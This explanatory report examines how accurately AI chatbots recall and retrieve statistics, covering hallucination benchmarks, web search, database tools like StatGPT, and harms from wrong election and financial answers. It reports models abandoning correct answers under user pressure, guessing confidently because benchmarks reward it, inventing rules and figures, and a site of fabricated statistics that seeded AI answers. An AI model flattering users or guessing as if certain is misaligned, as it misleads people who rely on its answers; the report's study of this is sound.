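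The headline makes the models sound weaker than the results show. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the models gave up "a significant share" of their correct answers, not all of them, and that the study doesn't give separate results for each model. Illingworth held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same three kinds of pressure as the study: disagreement, a claim to be an expert, and invented evidence. Only one of the three chatbots gave way. This was a very small test, but it suggests the result depends on the chatbot and on how the user objects.

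Asking again in a new conversation is a better check than arguing with the model, because the user doesn't reveal which answer they expect.

### When the model declines to answer

If a model reliably declined to answer when it didn't know, users could trust the answers it did give. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that were hard for the leading models of the time. GPT-4o and Claude both scored under 50%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong.

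Kalai and colleagues report that on the original test, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model was slightly better by the usual measure of accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. But for someone who already has an answer, the more relevant figure is how often the model was right when it gave one, which was 24% of the time for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

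*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of people, places and other subjects, found a similar contrast. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, because Llama abstained more often. Abstaining can also leave many questions unanswered, as with GPT-5-Mini, which declined to answer about half.

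The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 questions in fields such as business, law and health, each with a short, exact answer. Models have no documents or tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions and partly correct answers counted as zero.

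Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all the questions, not 81% of them.

The last column of the table shows the figure that matters most to a user, calculated from the published scores. The 2025 results are from Jackson and colleagues, and the 2026 results are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

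| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Share right, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

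In 2025, GPT-5's answers were wrong more often than right, even though it was instructed to answer only when confident. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon abstained on many questions but was right about 93% of the time when it answered. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini but also guessed more often. The improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the table suggests, because before the 2026 tests Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

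A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was only 26% because it declined so many questions, and Jackson and colleagues put it in their "higher reliability" group. But when it gave a definite answer, it was right only 42% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. By November, the lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, whose net score implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

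These percentages don't apply directly to everyday questions. Models would do better on common facts, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer. They might do worse on a statistic such as a county's unemployment rate, where many wrong values are plausible. The fact that a model gives a figure is weak evidence that the figure is right, since models gave more wrong figures as well as more right ones for well-known companies.

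### Why do models guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, so a model that always guesses will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when its answer would be a guess.

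If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and abstaining is better. More generally, suppose the test should reward an answer only if the model's confidence p is above some threshold t. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes the average score for answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. The paper mistakenly lists the penalty for 75% as 2.

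Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rules could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Because developers compete on these tests, the researchers expect training to keep favoring guesses. They don't think adding more hallucination tests will be enough, and want the existing tests to penalize errors and state how confident a model should be before it answers, as some school exams do.

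The arithmetic is right, but it shows only which behavior earns the best test score, not how much developers' training depends on those scores. The incentive to guess is real, but a developer can resist it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on half of SimpleQA, while most of the major tests still rewarded guessing.

*The System Hallucination Scale* summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. This would mean that better grading could reduce hallucination but never eliminate it. The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is partly about definitions. The proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, so in their account a model can always avoid hallucination by abstaining.

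Another explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that are confident or agree with them. This is a more practical objection to the grading argument, because changing the public tests wouldn't change those ratings. However, Kalai and colleagues note that training on human judgments has reduced some kinds of hallucination, such as repeating conspiracy theories. Both explanations could be partly right, and the test results don't show which matters more.

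### Have the tests changed?

Jackson and colleagues cite the grading argument as a reason for AA-Omniscience's penalty. Artificial Analysis then added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its overall index of model ability and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But Artificial Analysis still publishes results for two others of the nine, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

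AA-Omniscience only partly follows the proposal. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, but the instructions say only that abstaining is better than being wrong. Someone looking up a drug dose would want a much higher threshold.

The scoring still encourages false precision. Suppose a model is 60% sure that coal coke's heating value is 24.8 and almost certain that it is about 25. Answering "24.8" earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. Answering "25" earns nothing, the same as not answering, because it counts as only partly correct. So the model scores higher by guessing the decimal, although "about 25" would be a more honest answer to most users. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their framework, which treats small and large errors alike.

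### Do people notice wrong figures?

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Alansari and Luqman point out that older language models often produced nonsense, which made their mistakes easy to spot. A modern chatbot's false statement usually makes sense and fits the question. Illingworth noticed the invented 27% because of having co-written the paper, and could not have detected it from the summary alone.

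The layout of an answer can also make it seem more authoritative. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' focus groups on health information observed that chatbots often present answers as lists, which can seem complete and ordered by importance even when they aren't. The study didn't measure how much this affected participants' trust.

People may also defer to a machine even when they have reason to doubt it. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes evidence that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they "overlook cues signalling errors" or trust the system's judgment over their own. The evidence covers automated systems in general, so it doesn't show how often chatbot users miss a wrong number.

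Users' ratings of a chatbot's accuracy don't show whether they can tell a remembered number from a guess. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a UK survey in which 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate. Some of them may have checked the answers, but anyone who missed an error would also have rated the chatbot as accurate.

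Experiments that measure what people believe afterwards are more informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute had participants research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

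This is good evidence that using a chatbot to learn about a political issue doesn't generally leave people worse informed than searching. But it doesn't show that users can detect errors. If the chatbots were mostly right about these issues, people could have learned from them without noticing the mistakes. Chatbots are also much more accurate on widely discussed subjects than on obscure statistics. A direct test would have to give people a mix of right and wrong figures and see whether they trusted the right ones more.

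### How much can a careful user check?

Even a user who suspects an error may not be able to confirm it. Saeed and Razniewski used Wikipedia and selected websites to check a random sample of claims from the encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted only 1.2%. For the other 30.5%, there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

The share of supported claims depended heavily on the subject. The encyclopedia began with one article, on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and grew as the model wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to. The evidence supported 94% of claims in articles one link away from the start and 56% in those six links away, although the share it contradicted stayed at 2% or less.

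Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is "silence, not error", meaning a lack of evidence rather than many falsehoods. This may be too generous to the model. No web page is likely to contradict a false detail about an obscure subject, so the detail would usually end up in the undecided group. The low rate of contradicted claims therefore doesn't show that the undecided claims are mostly true.

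A chatbot could make checking easier when it abstains. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model declines to answer but explains where to find reliable information. For an unemployment rate, it could name the agency and the exact series, and say whether the user needs the seasonally adjusted figure. If it only partly remembers a number, it could also give a range. "Between 5.5% and 6.5%" would be more useful than no answer and would make clear that the user still needs to look up the exact rate.

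## Does letting the chatbot search the web fix the problem?

Search helps, because a model with the official table in its input doesn't have to rely on memory for the figure. But several steps can still go wrong. The model has to run a search, and the search has to find the official figure, or at least an accurate and current copy. The model then has to pick the right series, unit, period and revision, and read the table correctly. If the figure isn't in the results, the model should say so instead of supplying one from memory.

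### How often do chatbots search?

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations that 613 people donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts. ChatGPT searched the web for 6.1% of the messages, Grok for 5.6%, DeepSeek for 4.8% and Claude for 2.6%. Searching became more common over the period the logs cover, so the latest rates are probably higher. Many messages, such as a request to rewrite an email, don't need a search.

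The marketing firm Graphite cites a similar figure from Similarweb, a web-traffic company, which found citations in 7% of ChatGPT's responses in the US. Semrush counted sessions instead of responses and got much higher figures. According to MediaPost, the share of ChatGPT sessions with search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, and it fell every month from November 2025 onward. The figures are compatible because a session can contain many messages. If each message had a 6% chance of triggering a search, about 46% of ten-message sessions would include at least one.

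ChatGPT searches the web when a question is about recent events, when the user asks for sources, or when the model lacks confidence, according to Search Engine Land's summary of the Semrush study. Asking for a source is therefore a simple way to prompt a search. Low confidence is a less reliable trigger, because the model can be confident and wrong.

How often a chatbot searches the web also depends on the model. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models from 2026, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In the donated logs, Claude had searched least often. The results may differ because the logs include older models and different questions.

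The developer's standing instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search the web. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's, so most of the gap between the two comes from the models themselves.

### The same model with and without search

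Amani and colleagues then turned search off and repeated the prompts for which each model had chosen to search. An automated judge rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
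| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search improved three of the models substantially, by 0.5–0.7 points. Claude's answers became slightly less accurate, though more complete. Claude searched so readily that it probably looked up many questions it could have answered from memory, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. The judge's ratings are rough, since they came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time. Each model also searched for different prompts, so the table can't show which model is most accurate.

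All four models scored higher on the prompts they answered without searching (3.85–4.42). Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. This may be right, but those prompts could also have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show how the models would have scored on them if required to search. The prompts were also ordinary user requests of all kinds, so the scores are only indirect evidence about questions that ask for statistics.

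### Figures that have just come out

The evidence is stronger for new, widely reported economic figures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour in the weeks before each official release. For three indicators, they had GPT-5 continue for five days after the release to check whether it would find the official figure.

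| Indicator | GPT-5's estimates before the release | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, March 2026 | about 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, March 2026 | 4.40–4.45% | 4.3% |
| GDP growth, first quarter of 2026 | 2.1–2.3% | 2.0% |

GPT-5's answers moved to each official figure within a day of its publication and stayed there with little variation. The model can't have recalled these numbers, because they came out months after OpenAI released it.

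The conditions were close to ideal, however. The prompt named the exact series and its unit, specified whether growth was over a month or a year, pointed to official sources and asked for the latest revision. A user who types "what's inflation at the moment?" leaves all of those choices to the chatbot. News outlets also cover these statistics heavily on the day they come out.

The estimates from before the releases are evidence of how well models use what they find, since there was no official figure to look up yet. Zhao and colleagues compared them with the median forecast in a Bloomberg survey of economists, using this score:

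score = (E_c − E_a) / (E_c + E_a)

E_a is the sum of the squared errors when a model's estimates are used to predict how US share prices would move in the minutes around each announcement. E_c is the same sum for the economists' forecasts. A score of zero means the model did as well as the economists. The method gives more weight to the statistics that usually move markets most.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, meaning its total squared error was about 0.8% smaller than the economists'. This is effectively a tie, which is impressive because the Bloomberg survey is very hard to beat and GPT-5 couldn't easily have copied it, since only paying subscribers can see it. The other three models did somewhat worse than the economists. In a later test, in July and August 2026, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent scored −0.080, while a team in which one agent did the research and another independently checked it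 scored +0.020. Checking may help, but two months contain too few releases to be sure.

### British growth in 1973

Old figures are a harder test, because fewer pages contain them and some of those pages are out of date. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a June 2025 test in which researchers asked a range of products for the quarterly percentage change in UK GDP in 1973. The researchers took the correct answers from the current website of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency.

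| Product | How it ran | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures (ONS) | | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | Online | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | Online | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | Online | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | Online | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google's search summary | Online | 9.6% | 6.5% | 5.8% or 3.4% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
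| Perplexity | Online | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude | Online | No figures | | | |
| DeepSeek | Online, no sources given | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Duck.ai (GPT-4o mini) | Online, no sources given | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, first of four attempts | Offline | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Offline | 4% | 3% | 5% | −2% |

DuckDuckGo's search assistant also declined to answer. Llama and the small DeepSeek model ran on a computer without web access, so they could only answer from memory. Llama gave four different sets of figures in four attempts. DeepSeek-R1 at least labeled its figures as hypothetical and recommended checking the ONS. The online DeepSeek and Duck.ai gave no sources, so they may also have answered from memory.

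Search helped here. The only fully correct answers came from products that could search, and ChatGPT was wrong by just 0.1 points in two quarters. Its error came from an old ONS page that was still online after the agency had revised the figures. The Market Research Society suspects that Copilot's first attempt also used a superseded page. If so, it was a different page from the one ChatGPT cited, because none of Copilot's four figures match that page.

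Claude found the correct ONS page, but it looked at the yearly data instead of the quarterly data and gave no figures. This failure was much less harmful than inventing a number would have been.

Google's summary was far off, even though the correct ONS page was the first search result below it. It may have picked the wrong kind of growth rate. Combining the four official quarterly changes gives the growth over the whole year to the fourth quarter:

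1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

This is growth of 3.7%, which matches one of the two figures that Google gave for that quarter. The summary therefore seems to have compared at least some quarters with the same quarter a year earlier. Most people would take the question, "quarter by quarter for 1973 what is the GDP percentage change", to mean the change from one quarter to the next, but it could conceivably mean the change from a year earlier.

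When asked again, Copilot corrected itself, Perplexity gave a different answer every time, and on a later day ChatGPT declined to answer and explained how to do the calculation instead. These results come from a single question, and the products have changed a great deal since June 2025, so the results are more useful as examples of how chatbots can fail than as a ranking.

A search can also find a page that was never accurate. *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Journal du Net, 2026) describes how its author set up a website with 50,000 invented statistics to see how AI search engines would treat them. Seven months later, some of the figures had appeared in ChatGPT's answers, a bank's research note and an academic article. This is one person's account, but it shows how a chatbot searching the web could find a false figure in a source that looks reliable, such as the bank's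 note.

### Growth rates for seven countries

The IMF's StatGPT paper of March 2026 tested a more typical request. Tebrake and colleagues asked ChatGPT and other AI tools for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025. The prompt told the tool to take the data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular report on the world economy. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the results for ChatGPT:

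| How they asked | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the report supplied | 5 | 14% |

These percentages are presumably shares of individual figures. They can't be shares of completely correct tables, because 34% of ten attempts would be 3.4 tables. Each table has 56 figures, covering seven countries over eight years, so at 17% an average table would have nine or ten right.

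ChatGPT could very probably search the web when the IMF ran the test, and a request for the latest issue of a report should trigger a search. But the percentages combine all the attempts of each kind, so they don't show how often it searched or whether its answers were better when it searched.

ChatGPT may have scored higher in a single conversation because its earlier tables stay in the input, where it can copy them. One fairly good table at the start could then raise the score for all ten attempts, even if ChatGPT didn't improve with practice. The 17% score from new conversations is more relevant because they are closer to what happens when different people ask the same thing.

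The most surprising result came from supplying the report, since the model no longer had to find the right source. The difference between 14% and 17% means little with only five attempts in one conversation, but supplying the report clearly didn't solve the problem. The model still had to find the right tables in a long document and match 56 figures to the right countries and years.

Some of the wrong figures were probably close, because successive issues of the *World Economic Outlook* revise the same growth rates by small amounts. Tebrake and colleagues call such figures "dangerously 'reasonable'". In an earlier presentation, Tebrake gave the example of a chatbot that put government debt at 117.1 percent of GDP. The October 2024 report gave 123.256 percent for gross debt and 97.594 percent for net debt, which subtracts some of the government's financial assets.

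For now, Tebrake and colleagues suggest narrowing the request in stages, starting with the general subject, then naming a dataset, then asking for the particular figures. This lets the user see which series is chosen, but it removes some of the convenience that attracted people to chatbots.

### Asking an official database

The IMF's longer-term solution is StatGPT, a system that uses a language model to write a request to a database. The user asks a question in ordinary words, and the model translates it into SDMX, a standard format in which statistical agencies exchange data. The software sends this request to the agency's API, an interface that lets programs fetch data directly, and the database returns the published figure. For the US unemployment rate in the third quarter of 1994, the request would have to specify something like this:

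| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Country | United States |
| Series | Unemployment rate |
| Adjustment | Seasonally adjusted |
| Frequency | Quarterly |
| Period | Third quarter of 1994 |

With ordinary search, the model has to pick the number out of the pages the search engine returns. With a supplied document, it has the right source but still has to find the number in it. With a database request, the model chooses the fields and the database supplies the number, which is why Tebrake argues that there are "no hallucinations".

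This is right about invented numbers, but the model can still fill in a field wrongly. If it chose unadjusted monthly data for September 1994, the database would correctly return 5.6%, but the rate in the news was 5.9%, so the user would get a wrong answer from an excellent source. Data Stewards, in a commentary on the IMF paper, points out that such errors are more likely when the database has poor descriptions of its series. A system might then take a general word such as "inflation" to mean whichever inflation measure is easiest to find.

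The IMF's claim that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time" therefore holds only if the request was right. In July 2025 the Market Research Society considered the approach sound, but it had seen only demonstrations. StatGPT wasn't yet connected to Nomis or the UK Data Service, which both offer British statistics in the SDMX format.

### Google's two designs

Google had already tested two such systems, using Data Commons, in the 2024 study that also measured Gemma's recall of public statistics. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote 101 test questions, nearly all about statistics, such as how many US households include someone over 65.

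In the first design, retrieval interleaved generation, the model writes its answer from memory but adds a plain-language question next to each figure. Google trained Gemma to do this with about 400 examples. Other software identifies the statistic and the place in the question, fits them into a template such as "How many XX in YY", and fetches the figure from the database. The user sees both figures side by side.

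| Gemma version | Figures compared | Model's own figure correct | Data Commons figure correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 366 | 4.9% | 57.7% |
| 27 billion parameters | 114 | 16.7% | 58.8% |

The database's figures were far better than the model's, but about four in ten were still wrong for the question. In most of these cases, the software returned a related statistic, often when Data Commons didn't have the one the user needed. In other cases, the model's question didn't describe the figure accurately. For the larger model, the remembered figure was right and the database's was wrong about 7% of the time, so showing both has some value.

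In the second design, retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches data before it writes the answer. A small model breaks the user's question into simpler questions, and the software uses the simpler questions to fetch whole tables. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then answers from the tables, which averaged 38,000 tokens per question. About 99% of the figures in its answers were accurate, compared with 39% when Gemini answered without the tables.

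That 99% is far higher than ChatGPT's 14% with the IMF report, although both models had been given the data. One likely reason is that Google's system had already picked out the relevant tables. The scoring was also more generous, because the raters checked each figure against the table the system had fetched, so a figure copied correctly from an unsuitable table would have counted as accurate. The 99% also excludes the 71–76% of questions for which the system used no statistics from Data Commons. It is good evidence that a model rarely misreads a table it has been given, but it doesn't mean that the system answered 99% of questions correctly.

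Missing data was a major limit on both designs. In 2024, Data Commons had more than 180,000 statistical variables for the United States as a whole, far fewer for other rich countries, and fewer still for the rest of the world. So a database can be least helpful for the countries where language models are also worst at recalling statistics.

StatGPT applies the same basic idea to the official agencies' databases. The IMF paper recommends that those agencies open their APIs and describe their data series better, so that software can tell similar series apart. According to the Market Research Society, StatGPT's developers hope that companies such as OpenAI and Google will route statistical questions from their chatbots through it. Most users would then get database figures without having to know that StatGPT exists.

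### Errors that remain with the right source

A model can copy every figure correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the second Data Commons design, 6–20% of the conclusions the model drew from the tables were incorrect. For example, one list of the top five countries left out a country. Another 4–22% of the conclusions went beyond the data. In one case, the model inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families.

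Answers based on a web search can still include claims from the model's memory. Amani and colleagues found that the search results supported most claims in such answers, but not all. The unsupported claims probably came from the model's memory, and their accuracy was poor. A user could therefore see a retrieved figure and a remembered one in the same paragraph, with a link that supports only the retrieved one.

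Conversely, some claims came from pages that the chatbot had found but didn't cite, so a user who follows the links may be unable to confirm a correct figure. Sourcing was also the most common problem in a large international test of AI assistants on news questions, which Above the Law (2025) summarizes. Journalists assessed more than 2,700 responses and found that 31% had missing, misleading or incorrect sources, while 20% had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information.

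Even when a linked page contains the chatbot's figure, the figure may be out of date. In the test on British growth, ChatGPT linked to a genuine ONS page that contained its figures. The main clue that they were out of date was that the page's data stopped in 2018.

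## What harm do wrong answers do, and to whom?

A wrong figure does harm only when someone bases a decision on it and loses money, a vote or something else as a result. Most tests of chatbots measure only how often the answers are wrong. There is much less evidence about the decisions people make using those answers, and most of it comes from their own accounts. Most of the losses described in news reports are ones that users could have suffered but aren't known to have.

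### Voting rules

A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a firm called Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, explains that the researchers asked the seven products popular questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

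In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. So more than half of the wrong answers probably wouldn't have stopped anyone from voting.

Error rates differed widely between products. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four products averaged about 7%.

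NPR published the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the article, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI objected to a separate experiment, in which NPR pressed chatbots to name candidates, so its reply doesn't address the 13.9%. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Anthropic was due to add state-specific voting answers to Claude later in October, so at least some of the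 tested answers may predate that change.

The full set of answers had about ten citations each, so the chatbots were usually searching the web, not relying on memory alone. The error rate therefore doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from memory.

Other tests of election answers found quite different error rates. In a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of answers had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates of up to 48% for basic information. Even in Dewey Digital's test, only 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error when the researchers included every type of question. The rate depends so much on the questions and the marking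 that no single figure describes how often chatbots are wrong about elections.

When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong date, but it still leaves the voter without the information.

We don't know how many people failed to vote because of a chatbot. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting in one sampled week before the elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share above 5% on Election Day. But many of these users weren't asking about deadlines, and some of those who were presumably checked the answer, so multiplying the number of users by 5.9% would greatly overstate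 the number of lost votes.

### Financial questions

In September 2026, newspapers reported that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by the British company Saturn, which tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt. Saturn asked each model every question five times, for almost 11,000 answers in total. The 57% figure excludes one model that its developer had since retired.

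Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs six such elements, and a model gets each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass only 0.87⁶ ≈ 43% of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in the test. So "wrong 57% of the time" doesn't mean that 57% of the answers contained a false statement, because an answer could also fail by leaving something out.

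Randall's article gives the shares of some types of failure. The third column of the table below multiplies these shares by the overall failure rate, assuming that Saturn put each failure in one category. The last column is an interpretation, because Saturn's categories describe what was wrong with an answer, not where the error came from.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers | Possible origin |
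|---|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% | Recall, retrieval or judgment |
| Incomplete in another way | 37.1% | 21.1% | Mostly judgment about what to include |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% | Probably recall |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% | Old training text or an old web page |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% | Unclear |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Leaving out the warning that a pension withdrawal triggers a tax bill can be expensive, but it's a different problem from giving a false number. About one answer in 29 contained an invented rule, which is closer to the recall errors in earlier tests.

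On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, models failed 88% of the time. Many of those failures could be reasoning errors, since a model can remember every tax threshold correctly and still apply them in the wrong order.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which lose business if people ask a free chatbot instead. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that the company planned to launch a new product in September, the month the study came out. The errors are still real, but a company with different interests might have chosen easier questions or given credit for partly complete answers.

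The study is more useful for comparing models, since Saturn marked them all by the same rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best, a paid version of Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time, and the worst, the free Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%. People who can't afford an adviser are probably also less likely to pay for a better chatbot, so they would get worse answers.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

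A lot of money may depend on such answers. About 382,000 British adults without a financial adviser have used AI tools to help make decisions about a total of £47.4 billion, or roughly £124,000 each, according to Professional Adviser's *AI becomes one of UK's leading 'advisers' with £47.4bn under influence* (2026). The analysis doesn't show how much of the advice was wrong, or whether people followed it.

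The most direct evidence about bad decisions comes from a survey of young Americans, reported in *80% of Gen Z and millennials are turning to AI* (Coacci, 2025). More than half of those who had used AI for financial advice said they had made a poor decision or mistake as a result. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as a mistake and whether the AI had caused it. Someone who bought a share on a chatbot's suggestion and saw the price fall might well report a mistake, even if every fact in the answer was correct.

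*AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, includes a secondhand account from Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell. She said some advisers had heard from clients who had received odd advice from AI and wanted to know whether they had already done any damage. The article doesn't give the outcome of any of these cases.

The same article describes an answer from Saturn's test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension tax rule. Anyone who acted on it could have faced a tax charge of £17,500, though nobody is known to have paid one. In another answer from the test, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan when they move abroad.

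A chatbot can also do harm by failing to correct a user's mistaken figure. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a test in which the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. The limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without pointing out the mistake.

Wrong figures also get into professional work. Randall mentions a warning from Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance firms, that most of these firms have sent clients an error generated by AI. The warning covers AI errors in general, not just remembered numbers. In a more specific case, the bank's research note repeated figures from a website of invented statistics, but its analysts may have found the website without a chatbot.

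Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading volume falls during ChatGPT outages, particularly for companies that have just released news. Outages make a good natural experiment because they usually have nothing to do with the companies being traded. The drop in volume shows that some investors rely on ChatGPT, but not that they trade on wrong figures or lose money.

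Traders may not be using AI for facts at all. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at AI providers, found that on two cryptocurrency networks, outages delayed the release of new trading programs while existing programs kept trading as usual. In that market, at least, traders seem to rely on AI to write code.

People who look up statistics are probably at greater risk in poorer countries, because models recall those countries' figures less accurately. Researchers can also be harmed if they trust a poor forecasting model because information from after the forecast date inflated its backtest results.

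### When many people get the same wrong number

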